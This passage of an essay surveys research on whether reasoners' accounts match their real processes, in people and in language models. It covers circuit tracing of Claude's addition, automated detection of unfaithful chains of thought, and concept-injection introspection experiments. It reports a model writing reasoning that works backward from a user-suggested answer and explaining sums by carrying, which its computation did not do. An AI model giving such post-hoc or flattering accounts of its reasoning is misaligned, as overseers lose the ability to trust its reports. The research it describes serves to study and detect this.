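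When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The model might have used a different method in this conversation than for a bare sum, so the researchers also traced how it produced 95 here. They found the same two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually carry the one, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal connections helped it produce correct totals. Their trace starts from the 95, so it supports their description of the addition more directly than their theory of where the explanation comes from.

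If this theory is right, the explanation is almost no evidence of how the model added the numbers. The same explanation could be true of another model. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes small models, trained from scratch on arithmetic, that do pass carries from one digit to the next.

### How researchers trace a computation

The units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million features, which are more specialized units. Only a small number of features are active at once. The researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. To study addition, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated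 each feature.

They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. This produced a diagram of how the model might have reached the answer. To test such a diagram, they suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

One of these tests used a citation from volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. To predict the year of publication, the model had to add 36 to 1959, and the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

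This is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit, but it does not rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. Swapping in the feature for numbers ending in 1 and 2 would be more informative. If the model carried, its answer to 36 + 59 should be 83, since there would be nothing to carry. If it used the two paths, it should combine the estimate near 92 with the last digit 3 to get 93.

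Tracing can also show where a number in a chain of thought came from. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems in which the model wrote 0.8 as an intermediate result. In one, it had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it calculated the root of 64. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine changed to fit it, while the model still got the square root right.

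The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked. The replacement model does not match the original exactly, and the researchers have to mark the difference as unexplained. The traces also left out what determines which earlier text the model attends to, so they could not show why it used the suggested answer for the cosine at all. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to trace attention and reports that the addition confirmed some earlier hypotheses the researchers had been unable to test.

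### Scoring the mismatch

It takes a trained researcher an hour or two to understand one of these diagrams, so nobody could check many chains of thought this way. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. Their program picks out the most informative words in each sentence of a chain and traces the computation behind them. It then builds two networks, one from the written sentences and one from the traced computations, and scores how badly they match:

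$$\text{score} = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left[\alpha\,(A_{ij}-B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i-y_k\rVert^2\right]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $x_i$ is a list of numbers that represents sentence $i$, and $y_k$ is a list that represents the computation traced for sentence $k$. $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between sentences $i$ and $j$, and $B_{kl}$ is the strength of the link between computations $k$ and $l$. The program chooses the matching $\pi$ that gives the lowest total. The first term measures whether the two networks have the same links, the second measures whether the matched items have similar content, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

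Shen, Tan and colleagues distinguish two faults. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. In a spurious chain, each step may look sensible, but the steps do not properly connect with one another, the question or the answer. The faults went with different parts of the score, as these correlations show:

| Fault | Mismatch in content | Mismatch in links |
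|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Spurious chain | 0.24 | 0.61 |

This pattern makes sense because the computation behind a written step may have little to do with what the step describes if the answer came first. If the steps do not connect, the problem should appear in the links between them.

The program correctly classified 69 percent of chains about logic questions and 77 or 78 percent on three other sets of questions. A language model that judged the chains from their text was right 53 to 74 percent of the time. But the labels used to score these classifications came from people who had looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the chains. A chain that reads well but misdescribes the process, like the model's account of carrying the one, could easily have been labeled wrongly. The results show that internal measurements help predict human judgments, which is weaker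 than showing that they detect false accounts.

Shen, Tan and colleagues also trained the program to give high scores to chains that people had labeled unfaithful and low scores to the rest, so the difference in average scores between those groups partly reflects that training. The contrast between the two faults is more informative, because the training labels did not distinguish them. The program may also need new training for each subject, because its performance on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms usually fell by more than half when it moved between algebra problems and the other subjects.

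### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared a model's reports about its choices with the choices themselves. They trained the model, Qwen3-32B, to choose for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a person cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. They then asked it how much weight each feature carried. Like the children with the canceling numbers, the model used what it had learned before it could describe it. Early in training, its choices fitted the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report on its choices.

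The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model from the early stage and one from the late stage, and trained both on the same new character. They measured how much each internal part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it.

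All the accurate reporters came from the late stage and all the inaccurate ones from the early stage, so something else that changed during training could have caused the difference in similarity. Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. A smaller model with 40 layers reported its preferences more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers too.

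### True at one level, false at another

Adults usually say they just remember the answer to a sum like 3 + 4, and Ericsson and Simon used this sum as an example of remembering. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) think this may be wrong. They timed 90 adults on all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, and a week later asked them how they solved each one. They looked closely at 51 people who said they remembered almost all the answers up to 10.

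For sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, these people took 47 milliseconds longer for each additional unit in the total, so 3 + 4 took about 190 milliseconds longer than 1 + 2. Uittenhove and colleagues conclude that people count through these sums so quickly that they don't notice. For most other sums up to 10, such as 3 + 6, the time did not rise with the total, which is what one would expect if people do remember those answers.

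Other researchers have explained similar results without assuming that people count. For example, people may remember smaller sums faster because they have practiced them more. Uittenhove and colleagues argue that differences in practice are unlikely to have such a large effect. Their interpretation is plausible, but researchers have misread a straight line in average solution times before. The reports and the main timings here also come from different sessions.

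Even if the fast counting is real, the adults may have accurately reported what they noticed. The experimenters had described remembering as having the answer come "spontaneously to your mind", and the adults may have experienced just that. They would still have been wrong about the process that produced the answer.

Measurements also describe a process at a particular level. Siegler and Stern counted five strategies among the children they studied, including the conscious and unconscious shortcuts. Siegler and a colleague later wrote a computer simulation that reproduced the children's behavior with only two strategies, ordinary calculation and the shortcut. The other patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation, or when the simulation had not yet used the shortcut enough to report it. The simulation's solution times showed the shortcut appearing suddenly, but it grew out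 of gradual changes in attention and in the strength of each strategy. Siegler concludes that whether an insight is sudden or gradual "depends on the level of analysis". Because the researchers designed the simulation to reproduce these results, its success shows that two strategies would be enough to produce them, but doesn't show that children have only two.

Researchers also describe addition in language models in several ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations. The model also uses this mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds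 separate circuits for different digit positions.

Some of these descriptions may be compatible with the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so a table of last digits and a dial with ten positions could describe the same operation. But the models may use different methods of addition, and newer models may use yet another.

Some models do something closer to carrying. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models anticipate a carry by looking one digit ahead. This usually works when adding two numbers, but it can fail on a sum like 147 + 255. The tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the ones, which are two digits away from the first digit of the answer. "I carried the one" would be roughly true of such a model, but it would lead a reader to expect the model to handle 147 + 255 as reliably as a careful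 pupil.

Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is partly true in a similar way. The total is right, and the model did combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorized fact. But someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes needs to know about the two paths, because a model whose estimate is too high could get 105, whereas a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85.

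## Testing whether the reporter knows more than an observer

Comparing an account with the measured process shows whether the account is true, but not how the reporter arrived at it. A tenant who says quiet mattered in their choice of home will often be right, because quiet matters to most people. A stranger who guessed this would be right just as often, and the tenant's report may rest on the same common belief as the stranger's guess.

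Privileged access is knowledge of one's own process that an observer with the same outside information would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement of your body. To test for privileged access, researchers need to know the real process and compare how well the reporter and a well-informed observer describe it.

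A model's accurate report about itself can look less impressive when compared with what an observer could infer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts Comsa and Shanahan's finding that, after writing a sentence, a language model could correctly identify its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. But a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, so it could have been judging by the style of the text, as any reader could.

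### When observers guess the same thing

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Bellows asked students to read a job applicant's file and judge her. They varied the facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then rated how much each fact had influenced their judgments, and observers who had not read the file guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The students' ratings closely matched the observers' guesses but mostly did not match the real effects, which the experimenters measured by comparing groups that had read different facts. For judgments of the woman's intelligence, however, both the students and the observers were accurate.

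This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people name plausible causes instead of observing the real ones. In 1978, Smith and Miller replied that several of the studies behind that theory used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear evidence that the students did have access to their own thinking.

Group averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee put a few students off badly and left the rest indifferent, and each student reported their own reaction correctly. The average report would be a mildly bad impression, which an observer might also guess, even though each student knew something the observer did not.

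Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to the subjects. The objection has some force when each person sees only one version of a file. The experimenters know what difference the coffee made because they have both groups' answers, but each student has only their own.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that treating agreement between reporters and observers as evidence against privileged access confounds the test. A student who remembers being impressed by good grades will give the same answer as an observer who assumes that grades impress people. Their agreement shows that the student could have answered without privileged access, but not that they did. A better test would use choices whose causes vary from person to person, so that common beliefs are a poor guide to them.

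### Working out what mattered to a chooser

People differ in what they want from a home or a movie, which makes such choices suitable for this test. A decision weight is a number for how much a feature moves a person's choices, and researchers can estimate it without asking the person anything. Suppose that homes differ only in size and quiet, and that researchers score each feature from 0 to 1. A common model gives the probability that someone picks home A over home B as:

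$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_s d_s + w_q d_q)}}$$

Here $d_s$ is A's advantage in size, $d_q$ is its advantage in quiet, and $w_s$ and $w_q$ are the person's decision weights. If A is larger by 0.5 and equally quiet, and the person picks it 95 percent of the time, then $0.5\,w_s$ must be about 3, so $w_s$ is about 6. If A is larger by 0.5 but also noisier by 0.5, and the person picks it 88 percent of the time, then $3 - 0.5\,w_q$ must be about 2, so $w_q$ is about 2. Size therefore counts three times as much as quiet for this person. Their report is accurate if they later rate the importance of size at 90 out of 100 and quiet at 30, and badly wrong if they reverse those ratings.

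The calculation assumes that the person trades one feature off against the other, but they might look only at size. To tell these strategies apart, researchers need pairs for which the strategies lead to different choices. If A is larger by 0.1 but noisier by 0.8, the person with weights of 6 and 2 will pick it about 27 percent of the time, since $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$. Someone who looks only at size will usually pick it.

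In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used nine features instead of two. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two real movies. They then rated how much each feature had mattered and said which, if any, of three common shortcuts they had used, such as deciding by a single feature. The researchers fitted a model of each strategy to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights and strategy with the person's report.

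Only 40 percent of people weighed all the features together. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone did, so they may have compared accurate reports with the wrong weights.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | People who correctly reported their whole strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 36% |
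| Movies | 0.57 | 47% |

Guessing would have given the correct strategy about 17 percent of the time. The high correlations for homes are partly due to the roughly half of the sample who decided by one feature and only had to name it. Without these people, the three correlations fall slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty had the lowest average prediction, 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for strategies, 36 percent, was almost exactly right, so they were not underrating people's self-knowledge in general.

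### Choosers against paid observers

High accuracy could still come from common beliefs, or from people noticing a pattern in their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and showed each one all the choices of one original participant. The observers then estimated that person's weights and strategy. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain any worse performance by the observers.

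The choosers still reported their weights more accurately than the observers did. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also more likely to report the right strategy. They therefore showed privileged access, which in this design means describing the process better than someone who has seen the same choices and shares the same general beliefs.

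The choosers may not have met this standard by observing their own decisions, however. Someone who has lived beside a highway may have known for years that they can't stand traffic noise, and could report giving traffic a heavy weight without having noticed anything about how they made these 100 choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. This makes it less likely that the choosers relied on beliefs typical of people like them, but it does little to rule out personal history, because two people of the same age and background can have lived with very different amounts of traffic noise.

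The experiment also made introspection easier than usual. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the features were in front of them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were not told to do this, and nobody had listed position on the table as a feature of the stockings. Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they attended to would predict that the participants would succeed where the shoppers failed.

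Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, are more pessimistic and argue that a large part of the mind stays inaccessible however much people introspect. Some of their best evidence comes from perception. After a long run, joggers say a hill is steeper than they otherwise would, but they can still tilt a board accurately to match its slope, so they are not reporting the information that guides their hands. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' results, since weighing the rent against the size of the kitchen is slower and more deliberate than judging a slope.

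People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how much people said they reflect on and understand themselves. Someone's claim to have good insight is therefore little reason to trust their account more.

### Giving a model preferences at random

Experimenters can train a language model to choose according to random preferences, but they cannot replace a person's lifelong preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 fictional characters, using a method they devised and Atkinson and colleagues later used. Each character had random weights from −100 to 100 on five features, so Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed 50 choices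 by each character and did not state the weights.

The researchers estimated the trained models' weights from new choices, much as in the example with two homes. The estimates closely matched the weights they had tried to instill, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they told each model to consider a choice and report only how heavily it was weighting each feature. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the model could infer its weights.

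| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After practice at reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights a model reported and the weights that guided the trained model's choices. The near-zero figures before training show that a model could not have guessed the weights from what people generally like. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the right weights for half the characters as practice and tested them on the other half.

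Practice also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. For new characters, whose choices reflected only what the model already believed about them, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models may have become better at reading their own preferences, but common beliefs could also have helped, because these weights were not random. Someone who knows that most people like cheap cereal could predict part of the model's behavior without access to the model.

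Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly without examining how it chooses. They also did not compare the model with an observer who had the same information. Someone who studied the 50 training choices for a character could estimate the weights too, perhaps more accurately than the model reported them. To show privileged access, the model would have to report the weights more accurately than that person, or than another model trained on the same examples. The results show that a model can describe something it learned only from examples, but they do not meet the standard that Morris and colleagues' choosers met.

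Atkinson and colleagues found a clear case in which models could report accurately without self-knowledge. Before the researchers trained any preferences into the models, all but the smallest described their own weights better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. After they trained in random preferences, two mid-sized models learned to choose well but tended to report the reverse of the truth, which the researchers cannot explain.

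They also tested more directly whether accurate reports and choices had a common source. They ranked the trained parts of each model by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of its behavior on the other task returned. Restoring a given amount of that behavior took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. This kind of evidence can show that a report depends on the process it describes, even if an observer could have guessed the same thing. But the measurements for the two groups overlapped too much to classify a single model, and some accurate reporters showed little sharing between the tasks. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the truth through a process unrelated to its choices.

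### Predicting one's own answers

An earlier experiment, in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), did include a well-informed observer. *Looking Inward* asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time at first and 49.4 percent after training on such questions. The observer was a second model trained on examples of the first model's behavior. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it had information the second could not get from the examples.

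This meets the standard for privileged access, but only to the model's answers. A model could work out what it would say and then read off the second character without knowing why it would say it, much as a person can imagine a menu and find out what they would order without knowing why. The comparison also assumes that the second model is equally good at learning to predict. If it is worse at the task in general, it can predict less accurately even when the first model has no private information.

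Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models without special training. A model's knowledge of grammar can be measured from the probabilities it gives to sentences, or by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. If the model consults its own knowledge when asked, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's, but they did not. This is compatible with Binder and colleagues' result, because a model may be able to learn self-prediction without already having the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that compares the two experiments, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

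A very simple observer is sometimes enough to undermine a claim of privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activity they produced inside a model. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could label new sentences better than chance, apparently by monitoring its own activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a basic classifier using only the words of each sentence, before the model had processed them in context. The classifier did as well as the model or better. When they derived the groups in a way that broke the connection with the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The original task therefore gave no evidence of privileged access.

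### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can rule out such observers by changing a model's internal activity without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude models' internal activity on prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then told a model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

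Someone who reads only the question cannot tell whether the researchers have injected a concept. If a model says yes more often when they have, it is using information that this reader lacks, so the design meets the standard for privileged access. The design also has to rule out that the model learns of the concept from its own words, as people might realize what is on their mind by hearing themselves talk. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if it reported the injected thought before naming the concept.

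Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 percent of the time with the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. In one failure, Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

These figures make a yes much more informative than a no. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so a correct report has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. A denial has a ratio of about 0.8, which makes it very weak evidence.

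Other researchers have since found the effect in models whose internal workings anyone can examine. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues' *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, detects an insertion. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues inserted the concept while the model was processing an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking, so the model had to rely on what remained from that processing.

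| Experiment | Model and conditions | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, depending on layer | 3.6–53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, depending on layer | 4.3–31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | The same, with its tendency to refuse requests suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
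| Macar and colleagues | The same, before training as an assistant | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, after a text arguing that models can introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The hit rates measure different things. Lindsey counts a hit only if the model names the concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report the probability the model assigns to answering yes, and the other experiments count any claim to have noticed something.

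Hit rates mean little without false alarm rates. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to notice an insertion about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports gave no information about whether one was present. The prompt also affects how informative the reports are. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the likelihood ratio of a yes was about 1.5 with the plain question and about 50 with the added text. The same kind of text cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, so no wording reliably brings out the ability.

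Some of the low hit rates seem to come from models detecting the insertion but still answering no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in the later layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that faded just before the output. Macar and colleagues found that some features in Gemma respond to the insertion and suppress others that produce a default no. Training that teaches assistants to deny having inner states may have strengthened this default, which would explain why suppressing the tendency to refuse had such a large effect.

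### What the model notices

An insertion might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the insertions did not make yes more common. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one and got less reassuring results. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to say yes when they asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did much better on questions about itself, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a bias toward yes doesn't explain the whole effect, but the raw hit rate of a model with this bias overstates how much it detects.

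Detecting an insertion is also easier than identifying it. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B named the right concept 13.9 percent of the time. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, their mistakes should resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this confabulation to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

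Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more knowledge of the content in their smaller model. When they listed nine concepts and asked the model which one they had inserted, measurements near its last layer favored the right answer for most of the concepts, but never for cats or bread. They accept that this may show only that traces of the concept persist in the model, not that the model recognizes them as inserted.

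Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect changes to their internal activity specifically or just anything out of the ordinary. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

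This is a fair objection to the claim that models monitor their own thoughts, but less so to the claim of privileged access, because a model that responds only to something unusual still has information that a reader of an ordinary prompt lacks. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, just as a person may feel that something is wrong before knowing what. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that a thermostat-like rule could do the same by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activity passed some threshold. Hits and false alarms alone can't distinguish such a rule from a model that represents its own state, so answering the question requires knowing how the detection works inside the model.

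An observer who can see the internal activity may do better than the model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully trained model was right 89.6 percent of the time in the best setting, while a simple classifier that read its activity was right 99.1 percent of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier scored 98.3 percent while the model was guessing. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that classifiers could recover information about an insertion when the model's reports were unreliable.

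The classifier had an advantage, because Rubin and colleagues trained it on 288 labeled trials but gave the model no examples. The comparison also does not show that the model lacks privileged access in the usual sense, since someone who reads only the text would be right one time in nine. The task is easy for anything with access to the network's activity. Even when the network's connections were random and untrained, a classifier found the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time. Success at such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model could report how it reached a diagnosis, where the relevant information may be much harder to extract.

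Training can improve a model's reports about its internal activity, but the improvement does not show whether an observer could make the same reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report internal signals and concludes that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training. It suggests training a different model to predict the first one's responses. Binder and colleagues used the same kind of observer.

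One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the ordinary question of how an answer came about. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if the researchers had also inserted the concept of bread into its activity before the reply. The visible text was the same in both cases, so Claude was using information that no reader of the conversation had. But the researchers had written the word themselves, so when Claude accepted it as intended, that information had led it to a false account of where the word came from.

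## How purpose, retelling and training shape accounts

People judging a process report can seldom look inside a model or compare the reporter with an observer, but they can usually find out how the report came about. The reporter may have been arguing for something or may have told the story many times. If the reporter is a language model, its developers rewarded some kinds of text during training and not others. These circumstances can make a reporter likely to give a particular account whether or not it is true, though they do not show that the account is false.

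### What the account is for

Einstein later claimed that only a formal principle could have led him to his field equations. In the second half of his career he looked for a unified field theory by mathematical means, and Janssen and Renn write in Physics Today that such claims "mainly served to justify his strategy". They trace the claims partly to a race with the mathematician David Hilbert, who was taking a purely mathematical approach to the field equations. Hilbert presented his equations on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his, and so appeared to have won. Janssen and Renn think this helps explain why Einstein later relied on mathematics and forgot how much the physics had contributed.

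A motive like this gives a physicist a reason to claim that mathematics led to the equations even if it didn't, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The claim may still be true, since a physicist who really had found the equations through mathematics would also recommend mathematics to others. A report that embarrasses the reporter usually has a higher ratio. Meselson had little to gain by telling Holmes that he had mixed up his tubes, and the centrifuge log confirmed an earlier attempt.

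Scientists also write papers to persuade readers. *Narrative stability in interview accounts* (Atkinson and Sampson, 2019) reports that the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay found two ways in which scientists explain discoveries. Some explanations present the result as following impersonally from the evidence, while others give a role to luck, circumstances and personalities. Papers mostly give the impersonal version, but the personal one is not necessarily more accurate. Successful people often include a lucky break in stories about their hard work, and such stories can flatter them too.

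### Two theories of rationalization

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and evaluate the arguments they hear. This would explain why people easily find support for what they already believe and are slower to look for problems with it. It also fits the behavior of the shoppers who defended a jam they had rejected. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* suggests that these shoppers cared more about justifying their decision than about checking what they had decided.

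One objection is that giving reasons also helps people who have nobody to persuade. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, people who gave reasons only to themselves still needed fewer moves. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people may use an ability in ways other than the one it evolved for. But then a listener can't infer from reasoning's evolved purpose whether a particular reason helped produce a decision or only defends it.

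The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that invented reasons can be useful to the person who invents them. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and they often contain information that people cannot put into words. If someone avoids an alley by instinct, they may later explain this by saying they believed it was dangerous. They had no such belief at the time, but the alley may well be dangerous, and they can now use that belief when planning a route. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" for this reason.

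The benefit Cushman describes depends on whether the habit or instinct was a good guide. A shopper who picks the right-hand stockings because of their position, but concludes that they like the knit, forms a mistaken belief about their own tastes. Even when there is a benefit, the person's account of how they made the choice is still wrong.

Neither theory implies that people are lying. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on the costs and benefits of confabulation, notes that people who confabulate answer a question when they could have said "I don't know". Interviewers can remove one reason to invent an answer by making clear that "I don't know" is acceptable, but this won't help the person discover the real cause.

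### The same story fifteen years later

Atkinson and Sampson compared two sets of interviews with five members of a research group that helped find the gene for myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. One researcher interviewed them in 1992, soon after the discovery, and Sampson interviewed them again in 2007. She analyzed her own interviews before reading the earlier ones.

The leader of the group told both interviewers about a stroke of luck. An American oil millionaire with the disease was looking for research to fund, and the group prepared an application that named the wrong chromosome. At a conference in Israel, the leader heard evidence for chromosome 19, hurried home and corrected the application just in time.

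The details of the story changed more than its plot. In 1992 the leader said the wrong chromosome was number 4 and described rescuing the application from the post. In 2007 the leader could not remember the number, but described asking the office staff whether the application had gone, hearing that it had not, and typing "19" over correction fluid. The later version is more vivid, but it lacks the wrong chromosome's number and may have changed where the application was.

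A postdoctoral researcher in the group told both interviewers that her hands shook when she had the film showing the crucial result. In 1992 she said they shook as she took it out, and in 2007 as she showed it to a colleague. In the first interview she also said she was glad she had already known that a competing group in London had found the same thing. In the extract from the second, she mentions the London result but not whether she knew about it beforehand. Her shaking hands appear in both accounts, but a historian would most need to check when she learned of the London result, because people later disputed when each group had learned what.

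Atkinson and Sampson did not investigate whether the stories were true, and they warn that similarity over time is "by no means a measure of their veracity". They suggest that people repeat important stories until the wording settles. Some of these stories had already taken shape by 1992. They chose two especially clear examples, so their article does not show how much of a typical interview stays the same.

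Repeating a story adds little evidence that it is true. Suppose a scientist is three times as likely to tell a story if it is true as if it is false, which gives the telling a likelihood ratio of 3. A second witness who told it independently, with the same ratio, would raise the combined ratio to 3 × 3 = 9. But if the scientist tells it again from habit, and would do so whether or not it was true, the repetition has a ratio of 1 and the combined ratio stays at 3.

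An early version can still rule out some explanations. The 1992 interview shows that the leader did not make up the millionaire story during the following fifteen years. To check the rest, a historian would need something like the application, which might still have "19" typed over another number. A change between tellings does not show that someone is lying, because people also adapt a story to the question and leave out different details.

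### Rewarding the right answer

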